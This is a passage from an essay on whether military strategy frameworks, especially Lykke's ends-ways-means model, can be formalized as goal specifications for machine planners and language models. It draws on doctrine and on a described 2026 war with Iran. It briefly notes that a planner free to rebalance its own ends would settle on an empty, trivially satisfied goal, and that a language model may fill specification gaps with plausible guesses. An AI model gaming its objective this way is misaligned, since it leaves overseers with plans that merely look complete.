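# Formalizing ends, ways and means: can military strategy frameworks tell a machine planner what a war is for?

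## What strategists mean by ends, ways and means, and what a planning program needs

Military planning turns a political decision to use force into orders that units can carry out. Western armed forces usually describe a strategy in terms of ends (the objectives), ways (the courses of action that should reach them) and means (the resources those actions require). Staffs add detail with other written constructs, such as end states, centers of gravity, lines of effort and statements of commander's intent. Together, these constructs have to convey a political leader's purpose down the chain of command to an infantry company.

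Planning has a much narrower meaning in artificial intelligence. A machine planner is a program that takes a description of a situation and a goal and returns actions meant to reach the goal. Someone has to write a specification, which states the goal and any limits and preferences in a form that a computer can check. Officers wrote the military constructs for other officers, who bring a good deal of background knowledge to what they read. The constructs still seem to offer much of the material for a specification, because they already break a war aim into conditions, tasks and resources.

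### The levels of war

Planners divide war into levels. At the political level, leaders decide what they want force to achieve. At the strategic level, governments and their most senior commanders set security objectives and commit national resources to them. At the operational level, commanders plan and run campaigns across a theater, and at the tactical level, units fight individual battles.

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (AJP-5), in effect since June 2026, describes how an aim is passed between levels. The North Atlantic Council, which represents all the member governments, gives tasks to SHAPE, the headquarters of the alliance's supreme commander in Europe. SHAPE issues directives to joint force commands at the operational level, and these give guidance to the component headquarters, which write the tactical plans. Each plan then goes back up for approval.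 By the time a land or air component starts writing its plan, two headquarters have already reworded the Council's aim.

In the United States the chain of command runs from the President and the defense secretary to the combatant commands (the headquarters responsible for a region or for a function such as cyber operations) and then to task forces. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 5-0 Executive Summary*, planners at the strategic level offer the President options and advice, while those at the operational level turn national guidance into specific activities. Strategic planners can therefore influence the ends too. A president may well settle on an aim because one of their options made it look achievable with the means available.

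### From guidance to orders

Strategic guidance is whatever political leaders tell the military to achieve, in speeches, directives, documents or conversation. It can be very short. *Authorities* (2026), Penn's slides for a Joint Staff course, lists the stated American goals in the conflict with Iran: eliminating its ballistic missile and drone capabilities, its navy and its defense industrial base.

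Operational design comes between guidance like that and a detailed plan. It is the part of planning that frames the problem and sketches the overall approach. The U.S. Air Force's *Methods of Operational Design* (2016) divides it into three steps. The commander and staff first study the environment, including who the actors are, how they relate to each other, and what end conditions each wants. Then they frame the problem by identifying its root causes and setting its boundaries. Finally, they describe an operational approach, the broad actions that should change present conditions into the desired ones. Mockel's *Setting Conditions* (2026), a set of slides for the same Joint Staff course, shows this change as a line from "current state" to "desired state", and labels design "problem-setting" and planning "problem-solving".

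The U.S. Air Force acknowledges that guidance from national leaders is sometimes not logically coherent, and that commanders may have to help clarify it, as they did before Desert Storm, the 1991 campaign to expel Iraq from Kuwait. If leaders have set no end state, the staff may have to draft one and recommend it. The authority of that goal then depends on whether the leaders who approved it understood what they were approving.

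Detailed planning follows. The Lightning Press' *Joint Planning Process (JPP)* summarizes the American process, in which the staff works out what the mission demands, draws up several courses of action (candidate ways of carrying out the mission), compares them, and writes a plan or order from the best one. NATO's seven steps cover the same ground: initiation, mission analysis, the development, analysis and comparison of courses of action, the commander's decision, and the writing of the operation plan. Most of the goal-setting happens early, in mission analysis, which produces the initial design and the first version of the commander's intent.

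### The doctrinal terms

The main American text is Joint Publication 5-0, *Joint Planning*, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Planning Series* presents as the keystone document of the field. Mockel dates the current edition to 1 July 2025. Readers need a defense access card to see the full list of joint publications, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Home*. The U.S. Air Force text gives the joint definitions as they stood in 2016, and the 2025 edition may word some of them differently. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also describe all doctrine as official advice that comes second to the commander's judgment, so its definitions are much looser than those in mathematics.

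In 2016, U.S. joint doctrine defined an end state as "the set of required conditions that defines achievement of the commander's ...". The U.S. Air Force adds that a force that has achieved all the objectives should, by definition, have reached the end state too. NATO defines an end state as a "political-strategic statement of conditions" for an acceptable conclusion, and counts diplomatic and economic objectives toward it alongside military ones, so a force could achieve every military objective and still miss the end state. (NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2019) used the broader wording "political and/or military situation".) American planners narrow the gap between the two definitions by separating the strategic end state from the military end state, which is the portion the force has to deliver. A computer could check for an end state under the American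 wording by ticking off a list of objectives, but NATO's wording requires a judgment about the political situation itself. Strategists also dispute whether wars have end states in this sense at all.

An objective is a clearly defined, attainable goal, such as seizing a piece of ground or neutralizing an enemy force. NATO adds that planners should normally phrase strategic and operational objectives in terms of the effect they seek on key audiences. Such effects are harder to check than the capture of ground, because a satellite can photograph a hilltop but not a population's attitude.

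A center of gravity is the source of power that gives a side its strength, freedom of action or will to fight. The U.S. Air Force uses the plural "sources", while NATO defines a center of gravity as "the primary source of power" but recognizes both a moral and a physical kind at the strategic level. A writer in Military Strategy Magazine points out that Western militaries have struggled to find a useful definition. Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who originated the idea, never gave a technical one.

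A line of effort is a series of tasks and objectives grouped by purpose, such as cutting off an enemy's money. On a planner's chart, it runs along a timeline through the desired effects and "decisive points" (events or places that bring a marked advantage) toward a center of gravity, an objective and the end state. NATO's lexicon has no entry for "line of effort", and its nearest term is "line of operation", a path that links decisive conditions to an objective. The U.S. Air Force notes that some American texts have used "line of operation" for both concepts.

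Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired result, meant to guide subordinates when the plan no longer fits. The U.S. Air Force wants it to state the military end state explicitly and explain how that fits the wider national and international one. NATO also requires a clear statement about protecting the civilian population. Commander's intent depends on its reader more than the other constructs do, because a subordinate who finds that a bridge in the plan has already been destroyed must work out what purpose the bridge was meant to serve.

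### What a planning program takes in

In its simplest form a planning problem has three parts: an initial state $s_0$, a set of actions $A$ and a goal $G$. A state is a set of facts that are true at some moment. Each action $a$ comes with preconditions, $\text{pre}(a)$, which are the facts that must hold before anyone can take it, and with effects, which are the facts it makes true, $\text{add}(a)$, and the facts it makes false, $\text{del}(a)$. Taking the action in state $s$ gives the new state

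$$s' = (s \setminus \text{del}(a)) \cup \text{add}(a)$$

The goal $G$ is also a set of facts. A plan is a sequence of actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$ in which each action's preconditions hold when it is executed. The plan solves the problem if all the goal facts are true in the last state $s_n$ ($G \subseteq s_n$).

For example, a traveler at home has to get to an airport. The initial state contains "at home" and "passport in drawer". A taxi costs £45 and takes 30 minutes, a train costs £12 and takes 70, and a bus costs £4 and takes 110. Each action has "at home" as its precondition and replaces that fact with "at airport".

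The goal "at airport" is either met or not. All three actions meet it equally well, and stopping a mile short fails as completely as staying home. A rule that determines whether any given state meets the goal is called a goal test.

A hard constraint is a condition that no plan may break, however much breaking it would help. For example, "spend no more than £30" rules out a taxi that costs more.

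A score ranks the remaining options. Suppose the program has to minimize money plus time, with each minute priced at 10p. The train comes to £19 and the bus to £15, so the program picks the bus. At 30p a minute, the train comes to £33 and the bus to £37, so it picks the train. The result changes only because somebody chose a different value for a minute.

In every version, the passport stays in the drawer, because fetching it would take an extra action and the goal doesn't include it. A human assistant would know that people go to airports to fly, and would have fetched it without being told.

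The choice between a constraint and a score matters a great deal in war. An order to limit civilian casualties could become a ceiling that no strike may exceed or a penalty that a valuable enough target outweighs, and the wording of the order fits both. The terms can also cause confusion, since military planners use "constraint" for something the commander must do and "restraint" for something the commander must not do, while in computing "constraint" covers both.

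This simplest form also assumes that nothing changes unless the planner acts, whereas NATO describes planning as a way of dealing with "changing conditions and a wilful adversary". Richer versions allow for chance and for opponents who act. They produce plans whose actions depend on what happens, instead of fixed sequences, but somebody still has to supply the goal, the constraints and the score.

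### The two vocabularies side by side

Military planning resembles machine planning in some ways. According to the U.S. Air Force, operations run from actions through effects and objectives to the end state, while planners work backward from the end state to the actions. Many planning programs also search backward from the goal. Penn's slides on legal authority list three questions for a commander: "What can I do?", "What may I do?" and "What should I do?" A programmer would recognize these as the available actions, the hard constraints, and the goal or score.

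| Military construct | Slot in a planning problem | What fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of the operating environment | Initial state, and the effects listed for each action | Motives and beliefs of the other actors |
| Means | Resources in the initial state; the set of available actions | Forces that allies may withhold |
| Course of action (ways) | The plan, which is the program's output | Leaders sometimes choose the way first and the end afterwards |
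| End state | Goal test | Conditions that call for political judgment |
| Objective | Subgoal | Effects on what people think |
| Line of effort | Ordered chain of subgoals | The purpose that groups them |
| Center of gravity | No standard slot; perhaps a fact on which many enemy actions depend | Will to fight |
| Rules of engagement, restraints | Hard constraints | Rules that turn on judging hostile intent |
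| Risk, criteria for comparing courses of action | Score | Weights that nobody has stated |
| Branches and decision points | Contingent plan | Events that nobody foresaw |
| Commander's intent | Goal, for the desired result | The purpose, which has no slot |

Some rows are already nearly formal. NATO's decision matrix has an "if" side and a "then" side. In its worked example, a commander must decide whether to move to an alternate logistics base. The conditions are that the base is ready, that the host nation can guard it, that the commander has the authority to move, and that the threat of a ground attack has degraded the primary base for more than two weeks. A programmer could code most of these conditions in an afternoon. But the example is about where to put supplies, which is far below the decisions that concern a head of government. The rows that cover the political aim have the most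 problems in the right-hand column.

Even if a staff filled in every slot, the political leader might not recognize the resulting aim. The first of the Iranian goals could be written as the goal test "Iran has no working ballistic missile launchers." A plan passes if that is true in the final state, even if the factories can replace the launchers within a year. The staff can add the factories, then a time limit, then perhaps the engineers who know how to rebuild, but each addition makes the operation larger and moves the test further from the leader's words. The leader may have wanted all of this, or only a few quiet years from a more limited operation. The leader's short phrase fits either aim, but the staff has to choose one to write the test.

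For a long time the question was mostly academic, because someone had to translate the prose into formal notation by hand before a program could use it. Language models have removed that step. The Pentagon's Thunderforge project, which began in 2025, set out to use them in the planning staffs of combatant commands. Such a model can take a directive as written and return a course of action. That course of action depends on a particular interpretation of "eliminated", which no one sees unless the staff asks for a specification.

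## Ends, ways and means as a formula

Most American officers learn to describe a strategy with the formula "strategy = ends + ways + means." Arthur Lykke, a retired colonel who taught at the U.S. Army War College, published it in 1989. A computer can't evaluate the formula as written, because it contains no numbers and no rule for assigning them.

### Where the model came from

The ideas are older than Lykke. Clausewitz wrote about means and ends, and Ernest King, who later commanded the U.S. fleet in the Second World War, defined strategy by its "ways and means" in a 1932 student thesis. Milevski (2019), in *Western strategy's two logics*, credits Lykke with establishing "ways" as a third term.

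Webb (2019), in *Rethinking Strategy*, reconstructed the history from archives, the Senate record and an interview with Lykke. Lykke came to the War College in 1976, after the Army had left him off its list of colonels for command. His department head told him to rethink how the college taught strategy, so he spent about a year reading in the library and listening to visiting generals and admirals. In the podcast *Lykke's Little Three-Legged Stool (Part I)* (Lykke, Duckenfield and Whitt, 2020), he recalled that each visitor used "strategy" to mean something different. The Navy's "maritime strategy" required 600 ships, and a few weeks later a Marine general described an "amphibious strategy" that needed ships of its own.

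The answer came to Lykke in a dream at about two in the morning. He saw a stool that represented military strategy, and on its seat an eagle that represented national security. The stool's legs were objectives, concepts and resources. In a second picture, someone had sawn off part of the resources leg, and the eagle was about to slide off. Lykke got up and sketched what he had seen. He later renamed the legs ends, ways and means because his father, a teacher, had always told him to keep things simple.

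Around 1981 two Army journals turned down Lykke's article about the model. But he edited the War College's strategy reader, so he could assign the article to students, and he stayed on as a civilian professor after he left the Army in 1984.

In January 1987 Lykke presented the model to the Senate Armed Services Committee, whose new chairman, Sam Nunn, was holding hearings on national strategy. Speakers from three other military colleges were also on the panel, and according to Webb they disagreed with much of what Lykke said. Robert Wood of the Naval War College doubted that leaders usually supply clear ends, and wanted strategists to prepare a range of options for changing situations. Dennis Drew of the Air University thought the model neglected the nature of the conflict, since a revolutionary war and a nuclear war call for different kinds of strategy. The senators didn't use Lykke's terms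 in their questions, and no later panel used the model. Lykke still remembered the day as a success. *Military Review*, one of the journals that had rejected him, published "Defining Military Strategy" in May 1989, and its cover showed the model as a Greek temple.

Webb concludes that the model spread because of Lykke's position and the mood of the 1980s Army, and that its soundness had little to do with it. That seems a fair account, but it doesn't settle whether the model is useful. The Joint Chiefs of Staff evidently thought it was, since they wrote in 2018 that every strategy has the same underlying logic of ends, ways and means.

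### The equation and the stool

Lykke limited ends to military objectives and called ways "strategic concepts", such as forward defense. He compared ends, ways and means to the legs of a stool, which have to be in balance. The angle at which the stool tilts represents risk, meaning the possibility of loss, damage or failure to achieve an objective.

Lykke applied the model to the Carter Doctrine, the 1980 American promise to repel any outside attempt to control the Persian Gulf. He took access to oil as one aim and translated it into military objectives such as free passage through the Strait of Hormuz. The way might be to rush forces in from the United States, but that could require more ships and transport aircraft than the country has, and buying them takes years. He suggested it might be wiser to change the way by stationing forces in the region.

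This reasoning is sensible, but it involves no addition. The three terms have no common unit, so nobody can add an objective to a course of action and an armored division. M. L. Cavanaugh, an Army officer, calls the formula a mental straitjacket in a 2017 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He observes that a set number of rifles doesn't convert into a sense of security, and that more weapons sometimes reduce it.

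Suppose a staff gets around the problem of units by scoring each term out of ten. A plan with no objective (0), a clever method (8) and plentiful forces (9) would total 17 and beat a plan that scores 5 on everything, which would total 15. Webb makes the same objection without numbers, arguing that a strategy can't survive the loss of one of its terms the way a sum can. Multiplying the scores would give any plan with a missing term a zero. But a bigger objective would still raise the score, as it does with addition, when in practice it makes success less likely.

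The stool follows a different rule, as Webb also points out. A stool with three short legs is as level as one with three long legs, so a government that wants little and spends little has a balanced strategy. A strategy could also fail even though its legs match. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy had a clear end, the removal of Soviet missiles, and more than enough force. He still had to choose between a blockade, air strikes, an invasion and several quieter options, and he couldn't tell from the supply of ships and aircraft which would work.

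### A formal reading

The nearest formal version of Lykke's idea is a choice under a limit. The planner picks a way that the means allow, so as to make it as likely as possible that the end holds after the adversary has responded:

$$w^* = \arg\max_{w \,\in\, W(m)} \; \Pr\big(G \subseteq S \,\mid\, s_0,\, w,\, r(w)\big)$$

Here $m$ is the means available, $W(m)$ is the set of ways that those means allow, and $w$ is one of those ways. As in the simple planning problem, $s_0$ is the initial state and $G$ is the set of goal facts, which here make up the end. The adversary's response to $w$ is $r(w)$, and $S$ is the state of the world afterward, which nobody knows in advance. $\Pr$ is the probability that all the goal facts are true in $S$, given everything to the right of the bar. $\arg\max$ selects the way with the highest probability, which is called $w^*$.

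In this version, the means limit what the planner can do, the planner chooses the way, and the end is the standard for judging the plan. Milevski's earlier essay *Whence Derives Predictability in Strategy* (2012) supports this division because he treats means as the real physical limits on action and judges ways by how they compare with the adversary's.

Risk becomes $1 - \Pr(G \subseteq S \mid s_0, w^*, r(w^*))$, the chance that even the best available way fails. This captures only part of Lykke's definition, which also includes loss and damage. A strategy can reach its end with ruinous losses, so a specification would need a limit on loss and damage or a score that includes them. Lykke's image of a tilting stool is little help here, and according to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Risk Management Theatre Strategic and Operational Planning*, he gives theater planners no clear guidance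 beyond it.

An American naval officer, J. C. Wylie, had already written down a rule for risk in 1953. A commander should go ahead when $pV > (1-p)C$, where $p$ is the probability of success, $V$ the gain from success and $C$ the cost of failure. Wylie meant the rule as a joke, because an Army witness had kept telling Congress that this or that was "a calculated risk" and he wanted to see what the calculation would look like. He added that nobody should put numbers into it, because doing so would dull the user's judgment.

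A program has to put numbers into the formula, or at least rank the options, and this requires several things that Lykke's version does not specify.

### How the way produces the end

The biggest gap is $\Pr$ itself. Lykke's formula includes a way and an end, but no reason to expect that one will bring about the other. Milevski notes that a label such as "Shock and Awe" would satisfy the "ways" part of the model as well as a detailed answer would. A program would have only the label, whereas an experienced officer also knows what tactics it covers and roughly what they tend to achieve.

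In *Ends+Ways+Means=(Bad) Strategy* (2016–17), the political scientist Jeffrey Meiser called the model a crutch and argued that it turns strategy into matching resources to goals. Officers ask whether they have enough troops for the job but forget to ask whether the job would produce the result. He wanted them to think of strategy as a "theory of success". In *Bringing a Method to the Strategy Madness* (2024), he restates this idea in more detail, arguing that a strategy should explain which actions will achieve which goals and why anyone should believe they will.

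A theory of success is the missing causal term. It lists the steps between the action and the result, which gives the planner grounds for a value of $\Pr$. Listing the steps can also show that success is less likely than it seemed. If a strategy depends on three things happening in turn, and each has an 80 percent chance once the one before it has happened, the chance of all three is $0.8^3$, or about 51 percent.

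Meiser adds a theory of the challenge, which explains what causes the problem and what harm it does, and a theory of failure, which describes what else the action might lead to. In formal terms, the theory of the challenge describes $s_0$ and how the situation is developing, and the theory of failure describes the final states in which $G$ is false. Meiser also disputes Lykke's account of risk, arguing that risk almost always comes from misjudging what an action will cause, and much less often from a shortage of resources.

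Meiser's example is the American withdrawal from Afghanistan in 2021. As he reads it, the Biden administration assumed that a fast exit would keep American casualties low and have no immediate effect on the country's stability. An obvious theory of failure was that a fast exit would make Afghan forces collapse. A check of ends against means might well have missed this, since leaving a country usually takes fewer resources than staying.

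Meiser admits that "theory of success" has since become a buzzword in planning circles. A theory of success also doesn't produce numbers by itself. A staff can draw the arrows from cause to effect in an afternoon, but wars are rare and differ greatly from one another, so any probability attached to an arrow would be mostly judgment. I expect the diagram to help more than the probabilities, because other people can see which arrow they disagree with.

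Another causal link, above this one, connects the military objective to the political aim. Lykke told the senators that the armed forces must translate political guidance into "feasible, doable military objectives", so the $G$ in the formula is already a translation of that guidance. In his Gulf example, the navy could keep the Strait of Hormuz open and the United States could still lose its oil if the producers refused to sell. A program that maximizes the probability of free passage cannot detect that failure.

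### The adversary's choice

The other large blank is $r(w)$. Milevski argues that war has an instrumental logic, because people fight for a purpose, and an adversarial logic, because somebody fights back. He thinks the ends, ways and means model leaves out the adversarial logic, so a strategist who relies on it can pick a plausible tool without knowing whether it will work against an opponent. Cavanaugh makes the same complaint, calling any strategy without the adversary at its core "professional narcissism".

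A small example shows how much this matters to a program. Suppose the means allow two ways of keeping tankers moving through a strait. The navy can bomb the missile launchers on the shore, or it can escort the tankers. The probabilities of success are invented:

| Way | If the adversary changes nothing | If the adversary makes its best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb the launchers | 0.80 | 0.30 (it hides the launchers) |
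| Escort the tankers | 0.60 | 0.50 (it lays mines) |

A program chooses bombing if it ignores the opponent's reply and escorts if it expects the best reply. Lykke's stool would be level in both cases, because the forces exist for either choice.

Someone has to decide which enemy response the program should plan for. Assuming the worst is cautious, but it may rule out a bold plan that a slow or badly informed enemy would never counter. Using the most likely response makes the program depend on whoever wrote the prediction. The program could also model the enemy as a planner with its own ends, ways and means, but someone would have to specify those too.

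Elkus (2014) points out in *Beyond Strategy as a Means to an End* that a strategist can balance ends, ways and means badly and still survive if the opponent balances them even worse. So no function of one side's ends, ways and means alone can determine whether its strategy is good.

The blank matters less when nobody is fighting back. Iain King, a former British defense official, gives the example of sheltering people after a disaster. The end is shelter for everyone, the way is for the army to hand out tents, and the means are the tents and trucks. He thinks the model suits tasks like this and annual budgeting, where enemies rarely interfere before the next round. King also finds it better for analyzing an opponent's strategy than for making one's own. Dale Eikmeier, an Army strategist, had already used the same three terms to look for an enemy's center of gravity.

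King also points out that adding means has uneven effects in war. One extra fighting unit can turn a defeat into a narrow victory, so the probability of success may barely change as forces grow and then jump. Economists usually expect each extra dollar to buy a little less than the one before, and a program that assumed such smooth, diminishing returns would tend to stop adding forces just short of the jump.

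### When the means can't reach the end

The formula returns an answer whenever at least one way is possible, so the program will recommend a way with a 3 percent chance of success if that is the best one. Lykke would say that the ends, ways and means were badly out of balance, but he gave no rule for which of them to change. In his Gulf example, he considered adding means and changing the way, but not choosing a less ambitious end.

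Antulio Echevarria, a strategist whom Elkus quotes, describes officers rebalancing the equation whenever a variable changes. They scale down the ends, increase the means or bring in new ways. A program allowed to do all three would quickly settle on an empty end, which is the easiest to reach because a goal with no conditions is true in every state of the world and so has a probability of 1. Any rule that rewards balance and lets the planner choose the end will push it toward smaller ends.

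To prevent this, somebody outside the program has to supply a threshold, the lowest chance of success at which the attempt is still worth making, and a ranked list of lesser ends to fall back on. For the strait, these might be free passage for all ships, then passage for convoys only, then a route around it. A staff can advise on the ranking, but it is a political decision, because presidents may disagree about whether convoys are acceptable or humiliating.

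Cavanaugh and King both object that ends in war don't really end. King argues that the real American aim in Iraq was a satisfactory relationship with the country, and that defeating Saddam Hussein's army was only a step towards it. On this view, the formula still needs a $G$, but the condition it contains must stay true for years and not just at the finish.

### Wrong but useful

Whitt (2017), who edited the War College's online journal, answers Cavanaugh on the college's behalf in *Wrong and Useful*. She starts from the statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong but some are useful. She considers the equation and the stool metaphors, and thinks Cavanaugh expects too much of them. She concedes that the model leaves out the adversary, the environment and adaptation to surprises. But she argues that a good strategist can stretch a metaphor, for example by asking what happens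 if the stool stands on mud instead of concrete, and can use other metaphors alongside it.

Whitt convincingly answers Cavanaugh's point about results. He notes that America's record in war has been unremarkable since the model took hold, while granting that correlation isn't causation. Whitt lists other possible causes, including domestic politics and relations between civilian and military leaders, and nothing in Cavanaugh's essay separates the model's effect from theirs. She also shows that the rival definitions still rely on the three terms. When the political scientist Barry Posen calls grand strategy a state's theory of how to produce security for itself, security is the end and "how to produce" is the way.

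This defense works for a teaching aid but not for a program, because a wrong model is useful only to someone who knows where it is wrong. Officers in a seminar know that enemies exist, even though the equation leaves them out. Milevski makes a similar point about Lykke's critics, and he thinks most of them are really complaining about careless users. A planning program given only ends, ways and means will plan as if nobody will respond.

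Whitt notes that the War College also teaches students to test a strategy for suitability, acceptability, feasibility and risk, which is closer to a specification. A strategy is feasible if $w$ is in $W(m)$ and suitable if $w$ would bring about $G$, and its risk is how likely it is to fail. It is acceptable if the result justifies the losses and resources involved, and somebody has to choose the weights for that comparison. These tests cover more of the formal version than the equation does, though still none of them deals separately with the adversary. The college has also replaced "balance" in its definition with "alignment", and Milevski complains that it doesn't explain the difference.

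Another defense, from Elkus, is that Lykke meant the three elements as questions to ask, not variables to fill in, and that an American defense community fond of rules turned them into something more scientific. This fits Lykke's reply to his critics in *Lykke's Little Three-Legged Stool (Part 2)*, by Lykke, Duckenfield and Whitt (2020), where he said he never meant the model as "the be-all and end-all" and invited people to improve it.

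I think this is the better defense, and it suggests a practical use for the model. A program needs variables, and people find the values of those variables by asking questions. The form would include Lykke's three questions and others that he left off, such as why this action would produce that result, what the adversary will do about it, and whether reaching the military objective would give the political leader what he or she wanted.

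How much a missing answer matters depends on the program. A conventional planner won't run without a goal, which is inconvenient but safe. A language model can write a complete strategy under the headings "ends", "ways" and "means" with half the questions unanswered, filling the gaps with guesses that look like the rest of the text. Staff officers might catch a bad guess about the enemy, because they argue about such things. They are much less able to correct a guess about which lesser end the president would settle for, because the president may not have told anyone.

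## Why political leaders leave their guidance vague

Military staffs sometimes have to guess what result their political leaders would accept. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. More than nine months later, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, told his staff to develop several theories of what the White House might consider a victory and what it would take to achieve it. CNN reported this on 7 December, as quoted in Political Wire's *U.S. Military Confused Over Trump’s Iran Strategy* (2026).

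According to the summary in The Jerusalem Post's *US military struggles to define victory over Tehran*, CNN called this an "unusual exercise" because a commander was trying to anticipate a political decision and then work backward to the military's part in it. One official told CNN that there had been several similar planning efforts in recent months. A spokesman for Central Command, Cooper's headquarters, declined to discuss its planning, citing security.

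Leaders leave guidance vague for both good and bad reasons. Anyone writing a specification needs to know which reason applies, because a staff can safely fill only some of the gaps.

### The stated aims of the war

The White House maintained that its aims never changed. In March, its *Operation Epic Fury* (2026) listed four: to obliterate Iran's ballistic missiles and the capacity to make them, annihilate its navy, cut off its support for armed proxies abroad, and ensure that it never acquires a nuclear weapon. The White House's *President Trump’s Clear and Unchanging Objectives Drive Decisive Success Against Iranian Regime* (2026) repeated the list in April.

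Other officials described the mission differently. At a Pentagon briefing on 2 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called it "laser-focused", according to the U.S. Army's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'* (2026). His list covered missiles, missile production, the navy, "other security infrastructure" and nuclear weapons, but not the proxies. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said at the same briefing that the aim was to defend the United States and to "disrupt, degrade, deny and destroy" Iran's ability to fight and keep fighting. Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, added roadside bombs to the list in a post quoted by The Daily Signal. CENTCOM's web page *Operation Epic Fury* describes the target as the regime's "security apparatus".

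| Who | What the wording covers | What a goal test would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| White House | Missiles and their production, navy, proxies, nuclear weapons | How much contact with proxies counts as support |
| Hegseth | Missiles and their production, navy, "other security infrastructure", nuclear weapons | Which units and buildings count as security infrastructure |
| Caine | Iran's ability to fight and keep fighting | Whether mines, drones and small boats count |
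| Leavitt | The White House list and roadside bombs | Whether the test extends to small workshops |
| CENTCOM | The regime's "security apparatus", with imminent threats first | Whether the police count |

Nieberg and Slayton (2026), in *The Pentagon classified the mission statement for Operation Epic Fury*, see Hegseth and Caine as diverging. The Department of War Inspector General, in the report to Congress *Operation Epic Fury* (2026), sets their statements side by side and treats Caine's as the broader version of the same mission. The statements are compatible as speeches, but they can give opposite answers when used to test whether the goal has been met. An Iran with no missiles, navy or nuclear program could still lay mines, an outcome that would arguably pass Hegseth's test and fail Caine's. In December American forces struck what they described as an Iranian sea drone trying to mine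 the Strait of Hormuz.

Caine's verbs also set different thresholds. Eliminating a tenth of Iran's forces would degrade them, but destroying them seems to require eliminating nearly all of them. President Obama's 2014 promise to "degrade and ultimately destroy" the Islamic State had the same ambiguity.

The public wording may be a loose version of a more exact mission statement. The Inspector General's report states that "the full OEF mission statement is classified" (OEF is Operation Epic Fury) and that Central Command kept refining and adjusting the mission after the war began. But if the classified text had settled what counts as victory, Cooper's staff would have had little need for theories about it in December.

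### Agreeing on the action but not the purpose

People can often agree on what to do while disagreeing about why, as the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). Lindblom thought officials compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, and treat agreement on a policy as the test of whether it is good. They do not first rank their values and then look for the policy that serves them best, as textbooks of the time recommended. His example was an extension of old-age insurance, which liberals in Congress supported to strengthen federal welfare programs and conservatives supported to reduce union demands for private pensions. Requiring them to agree on a purpose as well would only have started an argument.

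The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described the same habit among judges in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). Judges often agree on who should win a case without agreeing on a general theory of why. Sunstein also noted the reverse, that people can accept a broad principle but disagree about what it requires in a given case.

Officials can support the same military action for different reasons, or endorse the same war aim while disagreeing about what it means. One official might want a new government in Tehran, another only the destruction of missiles, and a third leverage for a nuclear deal, yet all three could approve the first night's strikes. They could also all endorse the sentence "Iran must never have a nuclear weapon" while disagreeing about whether a small, inspected enrichment program would violate it.

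U.S. leaders' public statements showed something like this split. As Just Security's *Clausewitz on Operation Epic Fury* recounts, President Trump urged Iranians to take over their government, Vice President JD Vance called regime change "incidental" within days, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio stressed missiles and the navy. Officials who agreed on an action but not its purpose would probably talk this way, but so would officials who had never discussed the purpose. The statements therefore don't show that anyone kept the aim vague to hold the group together.

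### Keeping options open

A leader who doesn't know how the enemy will react has a reason to put off choosing an aim. *Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) showed that a firm may do better to wait for information before making a decision it can't easily reverse, even when investing at once looks profitable.

The calculation carries over to war aims. Suppose a limited aim is worth 4 to a president whatever happens. An ambitious aim is worth 10 if the enemy government turns out to be fragile and −6 if it doesn't, and each is equally likely. Committing to the ambitious aim now is worth

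$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times (-6) = 2$$

so a president who has to commit today should choose the limited aim and its 4. A president who can wait a few weeks to see whether the government is fragile will choose the ambitious aim if it is and the limited one if it isn't:

$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 4 = 7$$

Staying vague is worth 3 more than the best early commitment. This result depends on invented numbers and on the assumptions that the opening strikes serve both aims and that waiting has no downside.

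Neither assumption fits the Iran war well. Just Security argues that regime change would have needed a much larger war, with a ground component and a plan for who would govern next, and the United States prepared neither. Trump could keep talking about regime change, but he didn't have the means to pursue it. Waiting also strained the forces involved. Officials told CNN that units had prepared for new strikes in recent weeks but were then ordered to stand down, and that these false starts had left the military "strung out".

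### Avoiding blame

Voters tend to punish losses more than they reward gains of the same size. The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians therefore often care more about avoiding blame than about winning credit. A measurable aim is risky for them because it gives opponents a way to prove failure.

Leavitt gave an example on the eleventh day of the war, when reporters asked about Trump's talk of Iran's "unconditional surrender". In CNN's *White House Holds Press Briefing with Iran War in 11th Day* (2026), she said the president meant that Iran would no longer have a ballistic missile arsenal to back its threats, not that the regime would announce its own surrender. Surrender usually means an act by the enemy that everyone can see, but under Leavitt's definition the White House could decide when Iran had surrendered.

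The Middle East Institute describes a similar pressure in the negotiations. It expects any agreement would almost certainly be worse than the 2015 nuclear deal, which Trump has derided for a decade, and that signing one would make the war look like a mistake. A president in that position has little to gain from writing down the terms he would accept.

Even the operation's end date is unclear. The Pentagon says it ended on 5 May, according to LaPorta's *Military personnel told last month to stop calling Iran conflict "Operation Epic Fury"*. The Inspector General's report on the operation covers the period to 30 June and notes that hostilities were continuing.

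Blame avoidance explains only part of the wording. The White House was specific about ships and missiles, which analysts can count, but vague about what Iran's government should do afterward, which bombing was much less likely to bring about.

### Hiding limits from the enemy

An enemy that knows how much its opponent is willing to sacrifice can try to hold out until its opponent reaches that limit. On the first night of NATO's bombing of Serbia in 1999, President Clinton said he did not intend to send ground troops to fight in Kosovo. Critics complained that he had told Slobodan Milošević, the Serbian leader, exactly what he had to survive. Hegseth avoided revealing such a limit in March by saying there was no timeline for the operation.

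This is a reason for leaders to conceal the least they would accept or the most they would sacrifice, but not the demand itself. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a threat meant to make someone act has to convey what they must do and that the harm will stop if they do it. Just Security criticizes the United States on the same grounds for using a great deal of force in the Iran war without having settlement terms ready.

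Secrecy also doesn't require vagueness, because a president can hide a limit from Tehran and still state it to Central Command in a classified document. If the public aims were vague mainly to hide limits, Cooper would have been among the first to know those limits.

### Finding out what one wants

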